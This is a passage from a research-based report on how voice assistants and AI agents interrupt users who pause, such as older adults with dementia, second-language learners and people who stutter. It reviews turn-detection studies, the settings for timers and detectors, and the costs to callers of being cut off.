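Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Alexa. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The word error rate averaged about 32 percent for people with dementia, 14 percent for those with mild cognitive impairment and 12 percent for those with normal cognition.

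People with dementia also spoke about 0.25 syllables per second more slowly than people with normal cognition, after the researchers adjusted for age and other factors. In the same analysis, each extra year of age changed speech rate by only about 0.002 syllables per second, so dementia mattered far more than age among these older adults.

Surprisingly, the share of silence was about 8 percentage points lower in the recordings of people with dementia. Cohn and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have paused less after saying "Alexa". Participants were also reading, so they didn't have to search for words.

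The way the researchers obtained the recordings may also have contributed. The recordings came from Alexa's own app, and the analysis of transcription errors used only commands that matched the script. If Alexa stopped recording at a long pause, the command would be incomplete and left out of the analysis, so the longest pauses may be missing from the data.

Because people with dementia spoke more slowly, Cohn and colleagues recommend that assistants wait longer before deciding a turn is over. The advice is sensible given the pauses in Walker and colleagues' study, but Cohn and colleagues didn't test it. They also found that people with dementia spoke more quietly, which may matter just as much because detectors can miss quiet speech.

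Two participants with dementia had so much trouble with the wake word, "Alexa", that the device recorded very few of their commands correctly, and they were left out of the analysis. The researchers also excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, who struggled to read the commands aloud. A cut-off rate would miss many of these failures because it counts only turns that the system has started to record.

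### A companion robot that interrupted

Irfan and colleagues tested a robot head that used GPT-3.5 to hold open-ended conversations with Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86. They recruited volunteers from the public, so the results concern older adults in general, not people with dementia. After the first study, they made several changes to the robot and retested it with different people.

| | First study (2022) | Second study (2023) |
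|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 28 |
| Language | English | Swedish |
| Silence timer | 1.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Sign that the robot had stopped listening | None | Red light, looking away |
| Average length of conversation | 9.2 min | 7.3 min |
| Interruptions per conversation | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Interruptions per minute | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The robot in the first study was set to wait 0.4 seconds longer than its default, but it still interrupted people about three times every two minutes. When it asked one woman what books she liked, she said "I... am..." and the robot stopped listening before she said "literature".

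Some of this had causes other than age. The participants were speaking a foreign language, and they sometimes paused to search for an English word or think about an unexpected question. Others had a lot to say, and because the robot stopped listening after 30 seconds of speech, it could miss part of a long answer even if the person never paused.

Irfan and colleagues credit the red light and the robot's gaze for the improvement in the second study. These probably helped, but the longer timer and the switch to Swedish must have mattered too. The researchers also told participants not to speak while the light was on. The light only worked if people saw it, but they often looked away while thinking, and one man mentioned missing it.

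Recordings showed that the robot interrupted people in 24 of the 28 conversations, yet 71 percent of participants agreed that it had not interrupted them. Some may not have noticed the interruptions, or may not have thought they mattered. A survey could therefore seriously underestimate how often a system cuts older users off.

Users can also learn to work around a system's timing. Rudaz and colleagues describe a study in which older adults learned to speak only when a voice assistant was listening. One of the robot's users said, "It takes time, you have to learn, you have to wait more." Learning this is harder for someone with dementia, who may forget it between conversations.

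Newer trials show that older people can benefit from voice agents despite such problems. UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026) describes a five-week pilot in which participants reported 16 percent less loneliness. But hearing difficulties, language barriers and "conversational hiccups" made it hard for some residents to take part.

### When the wait is too long

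The silence after a finished turn can last much longer than the timer, because the system also takes time to respond. In the first robot study, GPT-3.5 took another 2 to 3 seconds, so users waited more than 3 seconds in silence. They couldn't tell whether the robot was still listening or preparing a reply.

One man finished a sentence about using sign language over video and waited 3.5 seconds for a reply. When none came, he began to add something, and the robot talked over him. This would have been normal with a human listener, but the robot had stopped listening and missed what he added. Other exchanges went wrong in the same way, and people repeated themselves as a result.

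This is why Irfan and colleagues raised the timer only to 1.8 seconds. In the second study, GPT-3.5 took another 2.4 seconds on average to respond, so the total silence was about 4.2 seconds. If GPT-3.5 had taken only half a second, the robot could have given people 3.7 seconds to continue without replying any later.

Silence is especially confusing when the system fails without explanation. In the second study, GPT-3.5 sometimes returned an empty reply. The red light went on and off, but the robot said nothing. This happened to 11 of the 28 participants and left people unsure whether to wait or speak.

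*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* describes a trial in a hospital geriatric unit and notes that people sometimes take a delay to mean the robot isn't paying attention. They may then repeat a request that the system is already handling, or give up. A person with dementia might also forget what they had asked, though the study didn't test this.

During an automated health check by phone, the caller can't see a light or a robot looking away. The system could say "take your time" to show that it is still listening, but that could interrupt a caller who is searching for a word.

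## Are second-language speakers interrupted more?

Voice assistants probably interrupt second-language speakers more often than native speakers, because second-language speakers pause more to search for words. But no published study appears to report interruption rates for both groups. The direct evidence comes from interviews, recorded conversations with language learners and one company's figure. Native speakers can have a different problem if developers built the detector for other languages.

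### Searching for a word mid-sentence

*Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (Wu, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) explains why a second language is harder to speak. Learners know fewer words, have more trouble retrieving them, and can't yet turn a thought into a sentence automatically. When a word won't come, they may use another word, describe it or simplify what they wanted to say.

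Fluent speakers tend to pause between clauses, where they plan what to say next. Second-language speakers pause there too, but they also pause more often inside clauses. When a speaker pauses mid-clause, as in "Turn down the", the grammar usually shows that more is coming. Learners who leave out small words remove some of these clues, as do speakers with Broca's aphasia.

Pausing habits also carry over from a person's first language, so someone who pauses a lot in Mandarin is likely to pause a lot in English, even when not searching for words. Two learners at the same level can therefore have very different risks of being cut off. Differences in tempo between languages probably matter less, because average gaps vary by less than half a second, while searching for a word can take several seconds.

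More proficient speakers get stuck less often. In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication*, Qin, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 25 native Chinese speakers a translation tool to use during a video call in English. Each described the positions of objects on a screen to a native English speaker. The six who rated their spoken English below average used the tool a mean of 8.7 times, compared with 7.3 for the 14 who rated themselves average and 4.4 for the five who rated themselves good.

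These are requests for help, not pauses, and people may give up on a word sooner when a translator is available. But even the good speakers needed help several times.

### When accent or melody misleads the detector

An accent can cause transcription errors that mislead a detector relying on the transcript. If a caller says "I'll take the" and stops to think, but the speech recogniser transcribes it as "I'll take that", the unfinished phrase looks complete and the system may answer. The opposite error would keep the system waiting after the caller had finished.

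Text detectors seem to tolerate a fair number of ordinary recognition errors. The Turkish study *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* tested detectors on correct transcripts and on automatic ones with a word error rate of 19.4 percent. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen turn ending higher than a randomly chosen point within a turn, which would be 0.5 for guessing. With the automatic transcripts, the AUC of a detector trained on Turkish fell only from 0.783 to 0.748.

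But these were native speakers. A strong accent could cause more errors, or cause errors in the small words that show whether a phrase is complete. The accent results in τ-Voice and the lower TACT scores for speakers of Indian English don't settle this, because neither measures how often speakers are cut off.

Learners may also carry over the intonation of their first language. If that language often ends statements on a high or level pitch, a finished sentence in English could sound unfinished. A fall in pitch mid-sentence could make the speaker seem to be done.

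A learner's intonation probably matters less to human listeners than the words do, as the button-pressing experiment with Dutch recordings suggested. It could mislead a detector such as Smart Turn more easily, because the detector uses the sound without a transcript. No study appears to have measured how often a learner's intonation causes a cut-off.

### The same wait, too short and too long

The most direct comparison with native speakers is *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020), in which 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers used Google Assistant in English. Participants saw pictures of tasks, such as setting an alarm or changing the volume, and chose their own words. The researchers then interviewed each of them in their first language.

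The Mandarin speakers said the assistant sometimes reset or started talking before they had finished. One said that after thinking for a long time they had to wake the device again: "The command I said before is wasted." The native speakers complained that the assistant took too long to reply. One suspected that it was still trying to detect whether they had finished their sentence.

Both groups used the same assistant on the same devices, so this is a real example of a wait that suited neither. But interviews can't measure how often the assistant cut people off, and some of the delay may have been processing time.

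Wu and colleagues' workload study used the same participants. On a scale from 0 to 120, the Mandarin speakers rated their workload at 42 on average and the native speakers at 27. Counting interruptions would not reveal this difference in workload. But the Mandarin speakers did not need significantly more commands per task (2.1 on average, compared with 2.3 for the native speakers).

If the assistant had constantly cut off second-language speakers, they should have needed more attempts. They may have avoided being cut off by planning the whole command before speaking, which would also help explain the higher workload. The analysis also left out tasks that people failed to complete, which may include the worst cases.

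### Learners talking to newer systems

Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, recorded 78 university students of German looking for differences between two versions of a picture. Each student did the task once with a classmate and once with OpenAI's gpt-realtime. The table gives averages for the students' side of the conversations.

| | With a classmate | With the AI |
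|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Length of a turn | 7.7 s | 10.8 s |
| Words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Share of the session spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Share of a turn spent silent | 15% | 12% |

Scheinberg and colleagues conclude that students spoke more fluently with the AI and describe its style as patient. But they had set its silence timer to 200 ms, well below OpenAI's default of 500 ms, and counted only pauses of at least 300 ms, so the timer had run out during every pause in the data. If the AI had been heard before the student resumed, the silence would have counted as the end of the student's turn instead of a pause.

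Some of the apparent fluency may therefore come from the AI ending turns at the longer pauses. This can't fully explain it, because students' turns were longer with the AI than with classmates. A typical turn also contained more than a second of silence, so students often continued after the timer had run out. The study doesn't report how often the AI cut them off, though this could be measured from the recordings.

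Students who paused more were less satisfied with the AI. Among the 55 with complete surveys, satisfaction scores were about half a point lower for every additional 10 percentage points of a turn spent silent. Interruptions could explain this, but so could frustration at struggling with German. Most students still liked the experience, and 82 percent agreed that AI can be useful for speaking practice.

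Waring (2026), in *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, studied 30 conversations between English learners and ChatGPT, recorded between April 2025 and April 2026. In one, a learner describing a museum was searching for a word and had said "I could saw, uh, real" when ChatGPT interrupted with "that's wond-" and broke off. The learner then finished the thought with "real things" and "sculpture".

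Another learner tried three times to say what he liked about his weekend, then fell silent mid-sentence for three seconds. ChatGPT replied, "That sounds great." A human listener might also have spoken by then, but would probably have helped him find the word.

Waring also recorded learners talking to proficient English speakers. In one conversation, a learner was trying to describe the goods in Japanese outlet shops. She tried "leftover" and said she didn't know exactly. Before the learner had stopped talking, her partner suggested "it's not new", and she accepted the phrase. By a strict count this was an interruption too, but it gave the learner the words she was looking for.

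ChatGPT could also be slow to reply. After one learner described a quiet weekend at home, it said nothing for 0.8 seconds. She added that she would like to do the same next weekend, and it took another 1.8 seconds to answer. Waring doesn't count early or late replies, so her examples show that both happen but not how often.

### Speak's 80 percent reduction

OpenAI reported that interruptions fell by almost 80 percent with GPT-Live-1 at the tutoring company Speak. That would be a major improvement for learners, but the figure comes from "early evaluations" by a customer, and OpenAI published it to promote the model.

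The number of remaining interruptions depends heavily on the missing starting rate. If the earlier systems interrupted 40 of every 100 turns, about 8 interruptions would remain, and a learner would have a 57 percent chance of at least one interruption over ten turns. If they interrupted 5 of every 100, 1 would remain, and the chance over ten turns would be 10 percent.

OpenAI also doesn't say which earlier systems Speak used, how it defined an interruption, or how many learners took part. If most of the learners were advanced, beginners might still get interrupted often. The announcement says the new model gave learners more time to think, but not how long they waited for a reply after they finished speaking.

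Waring's recordings and the German study both predate GPT-Live, so they can't confirm or contradict Speak's result. An independent test would need to measure interruptions and response delays at several proficiency levels.

### Pressure to answer quickly

A fast reply can put pressure on a learner even if it comes after a finished sentence. In *ChatGPT Voice to Assist in German Language Conversation*, Dettinger (2026) describes a class of nine at Louisiana State University that practised with ChatGPT in spring 2025. When he sat in on their sessions, a few students panicked at how quickly it replied and almost forced out an answer. He had them pause the conversation, collect their thoughts and resume from the same point.

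Other students talked for five to seven minutes, and one liked speaking German "without the pressure". An AI can spare learners the embarrassment of making mistakes in front of a person and still make them feel rushed.

Silence can cause anxiety when neither speaker knows what it means. In Qin and colleagues' study, when the second-language speaker used the translation tool, the native English speaker received a message that began "Please be patient". The native speaker could reply with an emoji or a short note, so the silence no longer looked like a breakdown in the conversation.

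With the tool, the Chinese speakers' confidence in speaking rose from 4.5 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their anxiety about the conversation fell from 5.0 to 4.3, but the change was not statistically significant. Among the six speakers with below-average English, anxiety fell from 5.9 to 4.9, which was significant.

The study can't separate the effect of the translation from that of the message, and six people is a very small group. But an earlier tool that offered help with speaking without sending such a message made some users more anxious because of the awkward pauses, which suggests that the message helped. Users of ordinary voice assistants have no similar way to explain why they've gone silent.

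One interruption may also make the next more likely for learners, as described for people who stutter, but none of these studies tested this.

### When the detector doesn't know the language

Even without a learner's trouble finding words, native speakers can be cut off if a detector doesn't recognise how their language marks the end of a turn. *TurnTurk-GPT* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested LiveKit's multilingual text detector, which lists Turkish as a supported language, on six video calls between native Turkish speakers. When the evaluation was limited to silences (578 turn endings and 633 pauses), the detector's AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

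Turkish usually puts the verb last and uses suffixes to mark things like tense and person. "Eve gidiyorum" means "I'm going home" and could be a whole turn, while "eve giderken" means "while going home" and leads the listener to expect more. To test how much these suffixes matter, Bayrak and colleagues cut the last word of each turn down to its first four letters. Their Turkish detector's score for finding turn endings fell by 44 percent, compared with only 2 percent when they shortened a word from the middle of the turn instead.

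Their Turkish detector did only a little better, though. For the same silences, it reached an AUC of 0.638 on recordings it had not been trained on, and 0.594 when the speakers were also new. As in the pizza example, you often can't tell from the words alone whether a speaker will continue.

The choice of threshold may have done more harm than the weak ranking. At the threshold LiveKit recommends for Turkish, its detector wrongly predicted the end of a turn before 85.5 percent of the pauses. Only 47 percent of the pauses lasted longer than half a second, LiveKit's default minimum wait. If the false predictions were equally common before short and long pauses, the system would interrupt the speaker at about 40 percent of pauses. A plain half-second timer would interrupt at 47 percent, so the detector would prevent only about one interruption in seven.

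When the settings instead limited interruptions to 15 or 20 percent of pauses, the Turkish-trained detector saved only 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per reply compared with LiveKit's. These numbers are rough because they come from only six speakers. They also apply to LiveKit's older text detector, not the 2026 model that uses sound.

Detectors that use sound can also have trouble with a language they weren't trained on. Smart Turn was trained on 23 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, but not Tamil. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) tested version 3.2 on 4,168 clips from Tamil telephone calls, and the detector classified 36.4 percent of the unfinished turns as finished. Its overall accuracy was 70.3 percent, while a detector that classified every clip as finished would have scored 63.1 percent.

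Santhoshkumar then trained detectors of the same design on other calls from the same collection. The better one reached 86.1 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.921, compared with an AUC of 0.751 for Smart Turn. The better detector still classified about a quarter of the unfinished turns as finished.

Language may explain only part of the improvement. Training on these calls also adapted the detector to the sound of Tamil phone lines and call-centre conversations, and some agents probably appeared in both the training and test calls. Smart Turn also cut off 29 percent of utterances in the English call-centre test described earlier, although the two tests counted errors differently.

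Some interruptions also go uncounted because of how the clips were labelled. An AI model labelled each clip by whether the sentence sounded finished, not by whether the speaker went on. It marked about half of the pauses within one person's talk as finished. A detector that ended the turn at one of those pauses would be scored as correct, even if the caller was about to start another sentence.

Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) got much better results in *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, using phone calls in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese. They left the sound-processing part of a multilingual speech recogniser unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, one language at a time.

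The classifier's average AUC was 0.888 when tested on the language it was trained on, and only 0.017 lower on the other four languages. A threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of turns in one language produced a similar rate in the others, between 3.5 and 6.5 percent.

Leaving the recogniser unchanged may be part of the reason. When Sharon and colleagues retrained its top two layers on one language, the detector improved on that language, but the drop on the others grew from 0.017 to 0.023. Santhoshkumar trained every layer, as the makers of Smart Turn do. Training every layer may weaken what the recogniser has learned about turn endings across languages.

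The study is also mildly reassuring about learners who keep the intonation of their first language. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, yet classifiers transferred to Mandarin about as well as to most of the other languages. Sharon and colleagues suggest that speakers also mark endings by lengthening sounds and letting their voices fade. These learners may still give those cues, though the study didn't test accented speech.

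It is much less informative about long hesitations. If a speaker was silent for more than half a second and then continued, Sharon and colleagues counted the silence as the end of a turn. Such cases made up 16 to 31 percent of the endings, depending on the language, with Spanish lowest and English highest. If a learner paused for a second to find a word, a detector that treated the pause as the end of the turn would have been scored as correct.

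## Which technical changes reduce cut-offs, and at what cost?

The surest way to prevent cut-offs is to make the system wait longer before responding, but this delays every answer. Other changes reduce the drawbacks of a long wait, let the user decide when a turn is over, or limit the harm from a cut-off. Each works poorly for some of the people who get cut off most.

### Longer waits

Developers can change how long most voice systems wait. The semantic mode in OpenAI's Realtime API has a setting called eagerness. OpenAI's code reference gives the maximum wait as 8 seconds at low eagerness, 4 at medium (the default) and 2 at high.

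In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) measured the effect of these settings. They played recordings of casual English conversation to GPT-Realtime and checked what it did when a speaker paused for at least 0.6 seconds and then continued.

| Setting | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person had resumed | Said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence timer, 300 ms | 26% | 72% | 1% |
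| Silence timer, 500 ms | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| Semantic mode, low eagerness | 6% | 88% | 5% |

The extra 200 ms prevented about a third of the replies that came during a pause. But both timers were shorter than every pause in the test, so the system still replied almost every time, usually after the person had started talking again. A user might well experience those late replies as interruptions too.

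At low eagerness, the system's first words came a median of 6 seconds after the pause had ended. Bastani and Modarressi tested this setting only on pauses, so they didn't measure how long the system takes to answer a finished turn, but it could probably take several seconds. The pauses typically lasted about a second, so we can learn little from the test about someone who needs four seconds to find a word. For people who stutter, the best evidence is still Apple's test of longer waits.

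Other toolkits have similar settings. *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026) explains how developers set LiveKit's minimum and maximum waits. With its newest detector, LiveKit shortens the defaults to 0.3 and 2.5 seconds, so developers whose users include slow speakers may want to raise the maximum. Microsoft's Voice Live API lets developers choose between silence-based and semantic detection.

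GPT-Live-1 has no such number to change. OpenAI suggests adding the instruction "Keep listening while the user pauses to think" if tests show that the model reacts to pauses. Developers can also add instructions during a conversation, according to OpenAI's session guide, so an app could have a "give me more time" button that sends one. However, the model may reply before it has processed the new instruction. Written descriptions of slow speakers also had almost no effect on the systems in the TACT benchmark.

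All these settings are in the developer's code, so someone calling a bank can't change them unless the bank provides a way. Some consumer products let users adjust the wait. In 2022, Apple added Siri Pause Time to the iPhone's accessibility settings so users can make Siri wait longer for them to finish speaking.

### Letting the user decide

A system can let the user signal the end of a turn instead of trying to detect it. LiveKit has a manual mode for this, which Campbell recommends for "push-to-talk" designs, where the user holds a button while speaking. Everyone in Apple's survey who had used such a button found it useful.

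Each method requires something different from the user. The table is based on what each action involves, because no published study appears to compare the methods across these groups.

| Method | Movement | Memory and language | Likely to be hardest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a button while speaking | Steady pressure for the whole turn | Remembering to hold and release | People with tremor or weak hands |
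| Press once to start and again to finish | Two short presses | Remembering the second press | People with dementia |
| Ask the system to wait | None | Saying the request | People with severe aphasia |
| Say a closing word, such as "done" | None | Remembering and saying the word | People who block on it or can't find it |
| Make a closing gesture | A movement the device can detect | Remembering the gesture | People with paralysis |
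| Type the request | Fine hand movements | Spelling and writing | People whose aphasia affects writing |

Pressing a button twice is easier on the hands than holding it down, but if the user forgets the second press, the system may never answer. A time limit would solve that but bring back some cut-offs. In the study by Walker and colleagues, people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease pressed a key after each answer, so memory problems don't always rule this method out. The method may be harder to use at home, with nobody there to explain it.

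A spoken request to wait works best before the speaker has difficulty, because someone in the middle of a speech block can't say "give me a moment". They could ask for extra time at the start of the conversation.

People who stutter often avoid words they expect to block on, but they would have to say a closing word at the end of every turn. A choice of several words would help. The system could also mistake an ordinary use of the word for the signal, as in "tell her the work is done by Friday".

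GPT-Live makes hold-to-speak difficult to build. An app can mute the microphone, but OpenAI's session guide warns that the model can keep generating speech while the microphone is muted. An app could instead block the model's sound while the user holds the button. The user could then take as long as they needed, but might miss an answer the model gave while its sound was blocked.

### Learning how long someone pauses

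A system could also adjust how long it waits based on the user's pauses. Cohn and colleagues recommend this kind of personalisation for people with cognitive impairment, following the principle that technology should adapt to people's abilities instead of making them compensate.

LiveKit has a "dynamic" mode that does this within the developer's minimum and maximum. It is off by default, and LiveKit's code reference lists a weight of 0.9 for its running average. A simple average with that weight would work like this:

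new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest pause

Suppose the system's estimate of the user's average pause starts at 0.6 seconds, which is right for speaker A in the earlier example. The user is speaker B, who pauses six times per turn for an average of 1.2 seconds. B's median pause is one second, but a few long pauses raise the average. If the system could measure every pause, its estimate would typically reach 0.9 seconds after B's first turn and 1.1 seconds after the third.

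The system can't measure the full length of the pauses it interrupts. Ten typical pauses for B would last 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.7 seconds. A one-second timer interrupts the last five, so the system records only the first five, which average 0.66 seconds. The estimate will stay near 0.66 however long B keeps talking, so the system will keep treating B almost like A.

The system can correct for this by counting each interrupted pause as lasting *at least* a second. Half of B's pauses would then count as longer than a second, which puts the median at about one second. With the same assumptions about spread and costs as before, the system could calculate that B needs a wait of about 3.25 seconds. If it interrupts more than half of someone's pauses, it can infer only that their median pause is longer than the current wait, and it needs a longer wait to estimate the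 median.

This correction works only if the system can detect that it interrupted someone. When the timer runs out, an unfinished turn looks the same as a finished one. If the user then talks over the reply, repeats the request or supplies a missing word, the system probably cut them off. A user who gives up does none of these things, so the system may count the abandoned request as a success.

The system also interrupts users while it is still learning their pauses. With a one-second timer, B would be interrupted about three times in the first turn alone. Someone who gives a single command and leaves would benefit only if the system remembered their pauses for next time, which means storing information about how they speak.

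Starting with a long wait and then shortening it would protect speaker B immediately, but speaker A would wait 2.25 seconds longer than necessary after each turn. Speaker A pauses only about once every two turns, so the system would need around 19 turns to collect ten pauses. It could shorten the wait sooner by treating several turns without a pause as evidence that A rarely pauses.

Adapting the wait to each speaker is least reliable for people whose speech varies a lot. Someone who stutters may speak fluently for several turns, which shortens the wait, and then have a three-second block. *Adaptive Endpointing with Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2023), from an Amazon internship, adapts to each utterance instead. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and learns what works best in each situation. Such a system could choose a longer wait if it detected stuttering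 early in a sentence, but it could still cut off someone who has a block after a fluent start.

### Preparing an answer without speaking

A system can wait longer without replying any later if it composes its answer during the silence and holds it until the wait is over. The early drafts in Udupa and colleagues' system have the same effect.

Suppose a system waits one second and then takes 1.5 seconds to compose an answer, so it replies 2.5 seconds into the silence. If it started composing after 0.2 seconds, the answer would be ready at 1.7 seconds. The system could then give the user 2.5 seconds to continue and still reply at the same time as before. For speaker B, the share of pauses that are cut off would fall from 50 to 6 percent.

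Drafting answers early wastes computation. Nearly all of B's pauses last longer than 0.2 seconds, so the system would start about seven answers for each turn B finished, compared with 1.5 for A. A company that limited drafts to save money would take the benefit away from speakers like B, who need it most.

Running a good detector all the time also takes a lot of computation. *Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (Yoo and Lee, 2025) reduces this by splitting the work between two models. A tiny model on the user's device only detects silence. After 200 ms of silence, a much larger model on a server classifies it as a pause or the end of the user's turn. Despite its name, the method doesn't prepare answers early.

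In one test, the split system needed about 38 times less computation than running the large model continuously. It was almost as accurate as the large model on synthetic speech, but considerably worse on real conversations, where its F1 score was 45.6, compared with 58.4 for the large model alone.

Some systems already start work before the user has finished speaking. In Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, Lin and colleagues counted how often each system used a software tool, such as a flight search, before the request ended.

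| System | Used a tool early | Interrupted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 41.6% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 47.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 13.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that early tool use doesn't predict interruptions, because Grok used tools early most often but interrupted only about half as often as Ultravox. Five systems are too few to establish that, and the two that most often used tools early also interrupted most. But Grok's results show that a system can often start using tools early and still let the user finish.

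Any work the system starts before the speaker has finished also has to be reversible. Searching for the wrong flight wastes a little time, but buying a ticket for it is a real problem. The system should therefore wait for the full request before it buys, sends or deletes anything.

### Recovering from a cut-off

If a system cuts someone off, it should stop talking as soon as they continue and join what they say next to what they said before the interruption.

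The first step is for the system to accept interruptions. LiveKit does so by default, but Campbell notes that developers can turn this off. It is harder to choose how sensitive the system should be. If it stops at every sound, a cough or an "mhm" will silence it, but if it ignores short sounds, it may keep talking while someone who stutters repeats the start of a word.

OpenAI's sample instructions tell GPT-Live to stop mid-sentence, listen until the user finishes, and respond to the latest request. This is right when a user changes their mind. But if the system cut the user off after "Remind me to call the", the latest thing it hears may be just "plumber", which makes no sense without the first part.

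Joining the two parts of an interrupted sentence worked very well in Addlesee and Eshghi's experiments, but real users may repeat some words, start again or drop the request. A language model can probably handle these cases if it receives both parts and is told that it interrupted the user.

Good recovery from cut-offs could lead developers to shorten the wait. Under the earlier rule for weighing cut-offs against delay, halving the harm of each cut-off would reduce B's best wait from 3.25 to about 2.7 seconds. B would then be cut off about once every three or four turns instead of once every seven. By that rule, the shorter wait is worth the extra cut-offs, but the rule doesn't account for the possibility that cut-offs make people stutter more or forget what they wanted to say.

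Recovery helps least when the user is stuck in a silent block or has forgotten the request.

### Training on different speech

Sharon and colleagues changed a detector's behaviour a great deal by training it on conversations instead of single utterances. Apple's improvement came from changing thresholds, and no published study appears to have trained an end-of-turn detector on speech from people who stutter or have aphasia and compared their cut-off rates before and after.

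The closest evidence is about recognising words. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public speech recogniser on recordings of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. Their best version got 7.81 percent of characters wrong, about half the official baseline's 15.26 percent. On new speakers, errors fell most for the people whose speech an ordinary recogniser transcribes least accurately.

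Better transcripts should help detectors that rely on words, but they don't indicate how long a particular pause may last. The study's recogniser had an error rate of 2.58 percent on sentences it had encountered in training and 6.42 percent on new ones. A turn detector could also score misleadingly well by learning where familiar sentences end, so developers should test it on new sentences as well as new speakers.

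Artificial pauses are a cheaper source of training data. Ok and colleagues inserted pauses into synthetic speech that averaged 0.7 seconds and lasted at most 3. Adding this speech to real recordings raised their system's F1 score on real conversations by only 2.5 points, from 43.1 to 45.6. Their large model judged 99.3 percent of synthetic examples correctly, but 81.2 percent of real ones. A detector trained this way would also have few examples of the longest blocks and word searches to learn from.

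Training on more real speech can also make a detector worse, as happened when Sharon and colleagues trained Smart Turn further on call-centre recordings. Developers need to measure cut-offs again after retraining and adjust the threshold if necessary.

The labels matter as much as the recordings. If developers used the multilingual study's half-second rule to label recordings of people who stutter, they would mark a two-second block as a finished turn and train the detector to interrupt there.

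## What would a respectful interruption policy require?

A respectful policy would have voice systems wait longer when they aren't sure the user has finished, let people choose their own pace, and limit the damage when they get the timing wrong. It would also allow a system to interrupt occasionally, for example to warn of danger. How far a company should go depends on how much a cut-off harms the user, which varies widely between calls.

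### What a cut-off costs

Someone who gets cut off may lose the request or have to repeat it, and repeating can be hard work. Of the 59 people in Lea and colleagues' survey who had used voice assistants, 13 said the physical effort of speaking kept them from using assistants more.

Being cut off can also make people feel that their speech is wrong. One respondent wrote that people often try to speak for them, and that when an assistant does the same, it "makes me not want to use it even more."

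For its *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility* (2025), the British stammering charity STAMMA surveyed 356 people who stammer about their most recent call to a business. Thirty-one percent said the other side had talked over them, 24 percent had trouble with an automated phone system, and 14 percent said the other side had hung up. One in five didn't get what they needed. One caller repeated a 14-digit tracking number to an automated line about ten times and ended up in tears.

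These figures cover calls answered by people as well as machines, so they don't give a cut-off rate for voice AI. STAMMA also recruited respondents through its own members and online community, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

### When the caller can't simply try again

Someone whose song request is cut off can ask again. In Apple's test of people with moderate or severe stuttering, the system cut off an average of 23.8 percent of each person's utterances. At that rate, if every attempt carries the same risk, it would cut off three attempts in a row only about 1.3 percent of the time.

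A bank, though, may ask for a name, an address, a date of birth and an account number. The chance of a cut-off in at least one of those four answers is 66 percent. The risk could be higher, since 94 percent of STAMMA's respondents had trouble saying words that identity checks require, and callers can't swap their own name for an easier word. According to STAMMA's *UK businesses failing in their duty to people who stammer* (2025), a failed call can mean someone doesn't report a lost bank card.

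On medical lines, the danger is that people stop calling. STAMMA warned at the launch of an earlier campaign that people who expect to be cut off or hung up on may delay booking a doctor's appointment or never book one. In STAMMA's *I find myself avoiding the phone completely*, a person whose date of birth starts with 30 describes automated systems registering it as 13, and wonders whether the call to the bank or doctor is really necessary.

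There is less evidence about emergency and benefits lines. One person in the 2025 survey had faced "a completely voice-based system to report an emergency", but the report doesn't identify the service. Only two respondents had made their most recent call to a government or public service. STAMMA's personal account *Challenging interactions over the phone* describes a government line that used the spoken phrase "My voice is my password" as a security check. The caller's stammer changes unpredictably, so the phrase could sound different each time.

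Automated job interviews may give an applicant only one attempt. Gerlach Houck, Herring and colleagues warn that the speech recognition used to process interview answers can't consistently recognize stuttered speech. If the system also stops recording during a block, the employer may judge an incomplete answer without knowing it was cut off.

A current complaint, though not about cut-offs, shows what can be at stake. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Deaf woman alleges AI bias in video interview process* (2025), a deaf employee of the software company Intuit says she lost a promotion after an automated video interview for which Intuit refused to provide human captioning. The ACLU of Florida reports that the ACLU and other lawyers have taken her case to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

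Businesses already use AI agents that interrupt callers. In *AI Receptionist Cutting Callers Off and Not Ending Calls*, a March 2026 post, a customer of the phone company RingCentral complained that its AI receptionist interrupted people while they gave their email addresses or explained why they were calling (The First Step, 2026). This is a single report with no figures, but if the receptionist answers every call, callers may have no other way to reach the business by phone.

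### Wait longer when unsure

The right wait depends partly on how much harm a cut-off does. The earlier examples treated one cut-off as being as bad as 5.6 seconds of delay. The best wait was then one second for speaker A, who pauses rarely and briefly, and 3.25 seconds for speaker B, who pauses six times per turn.

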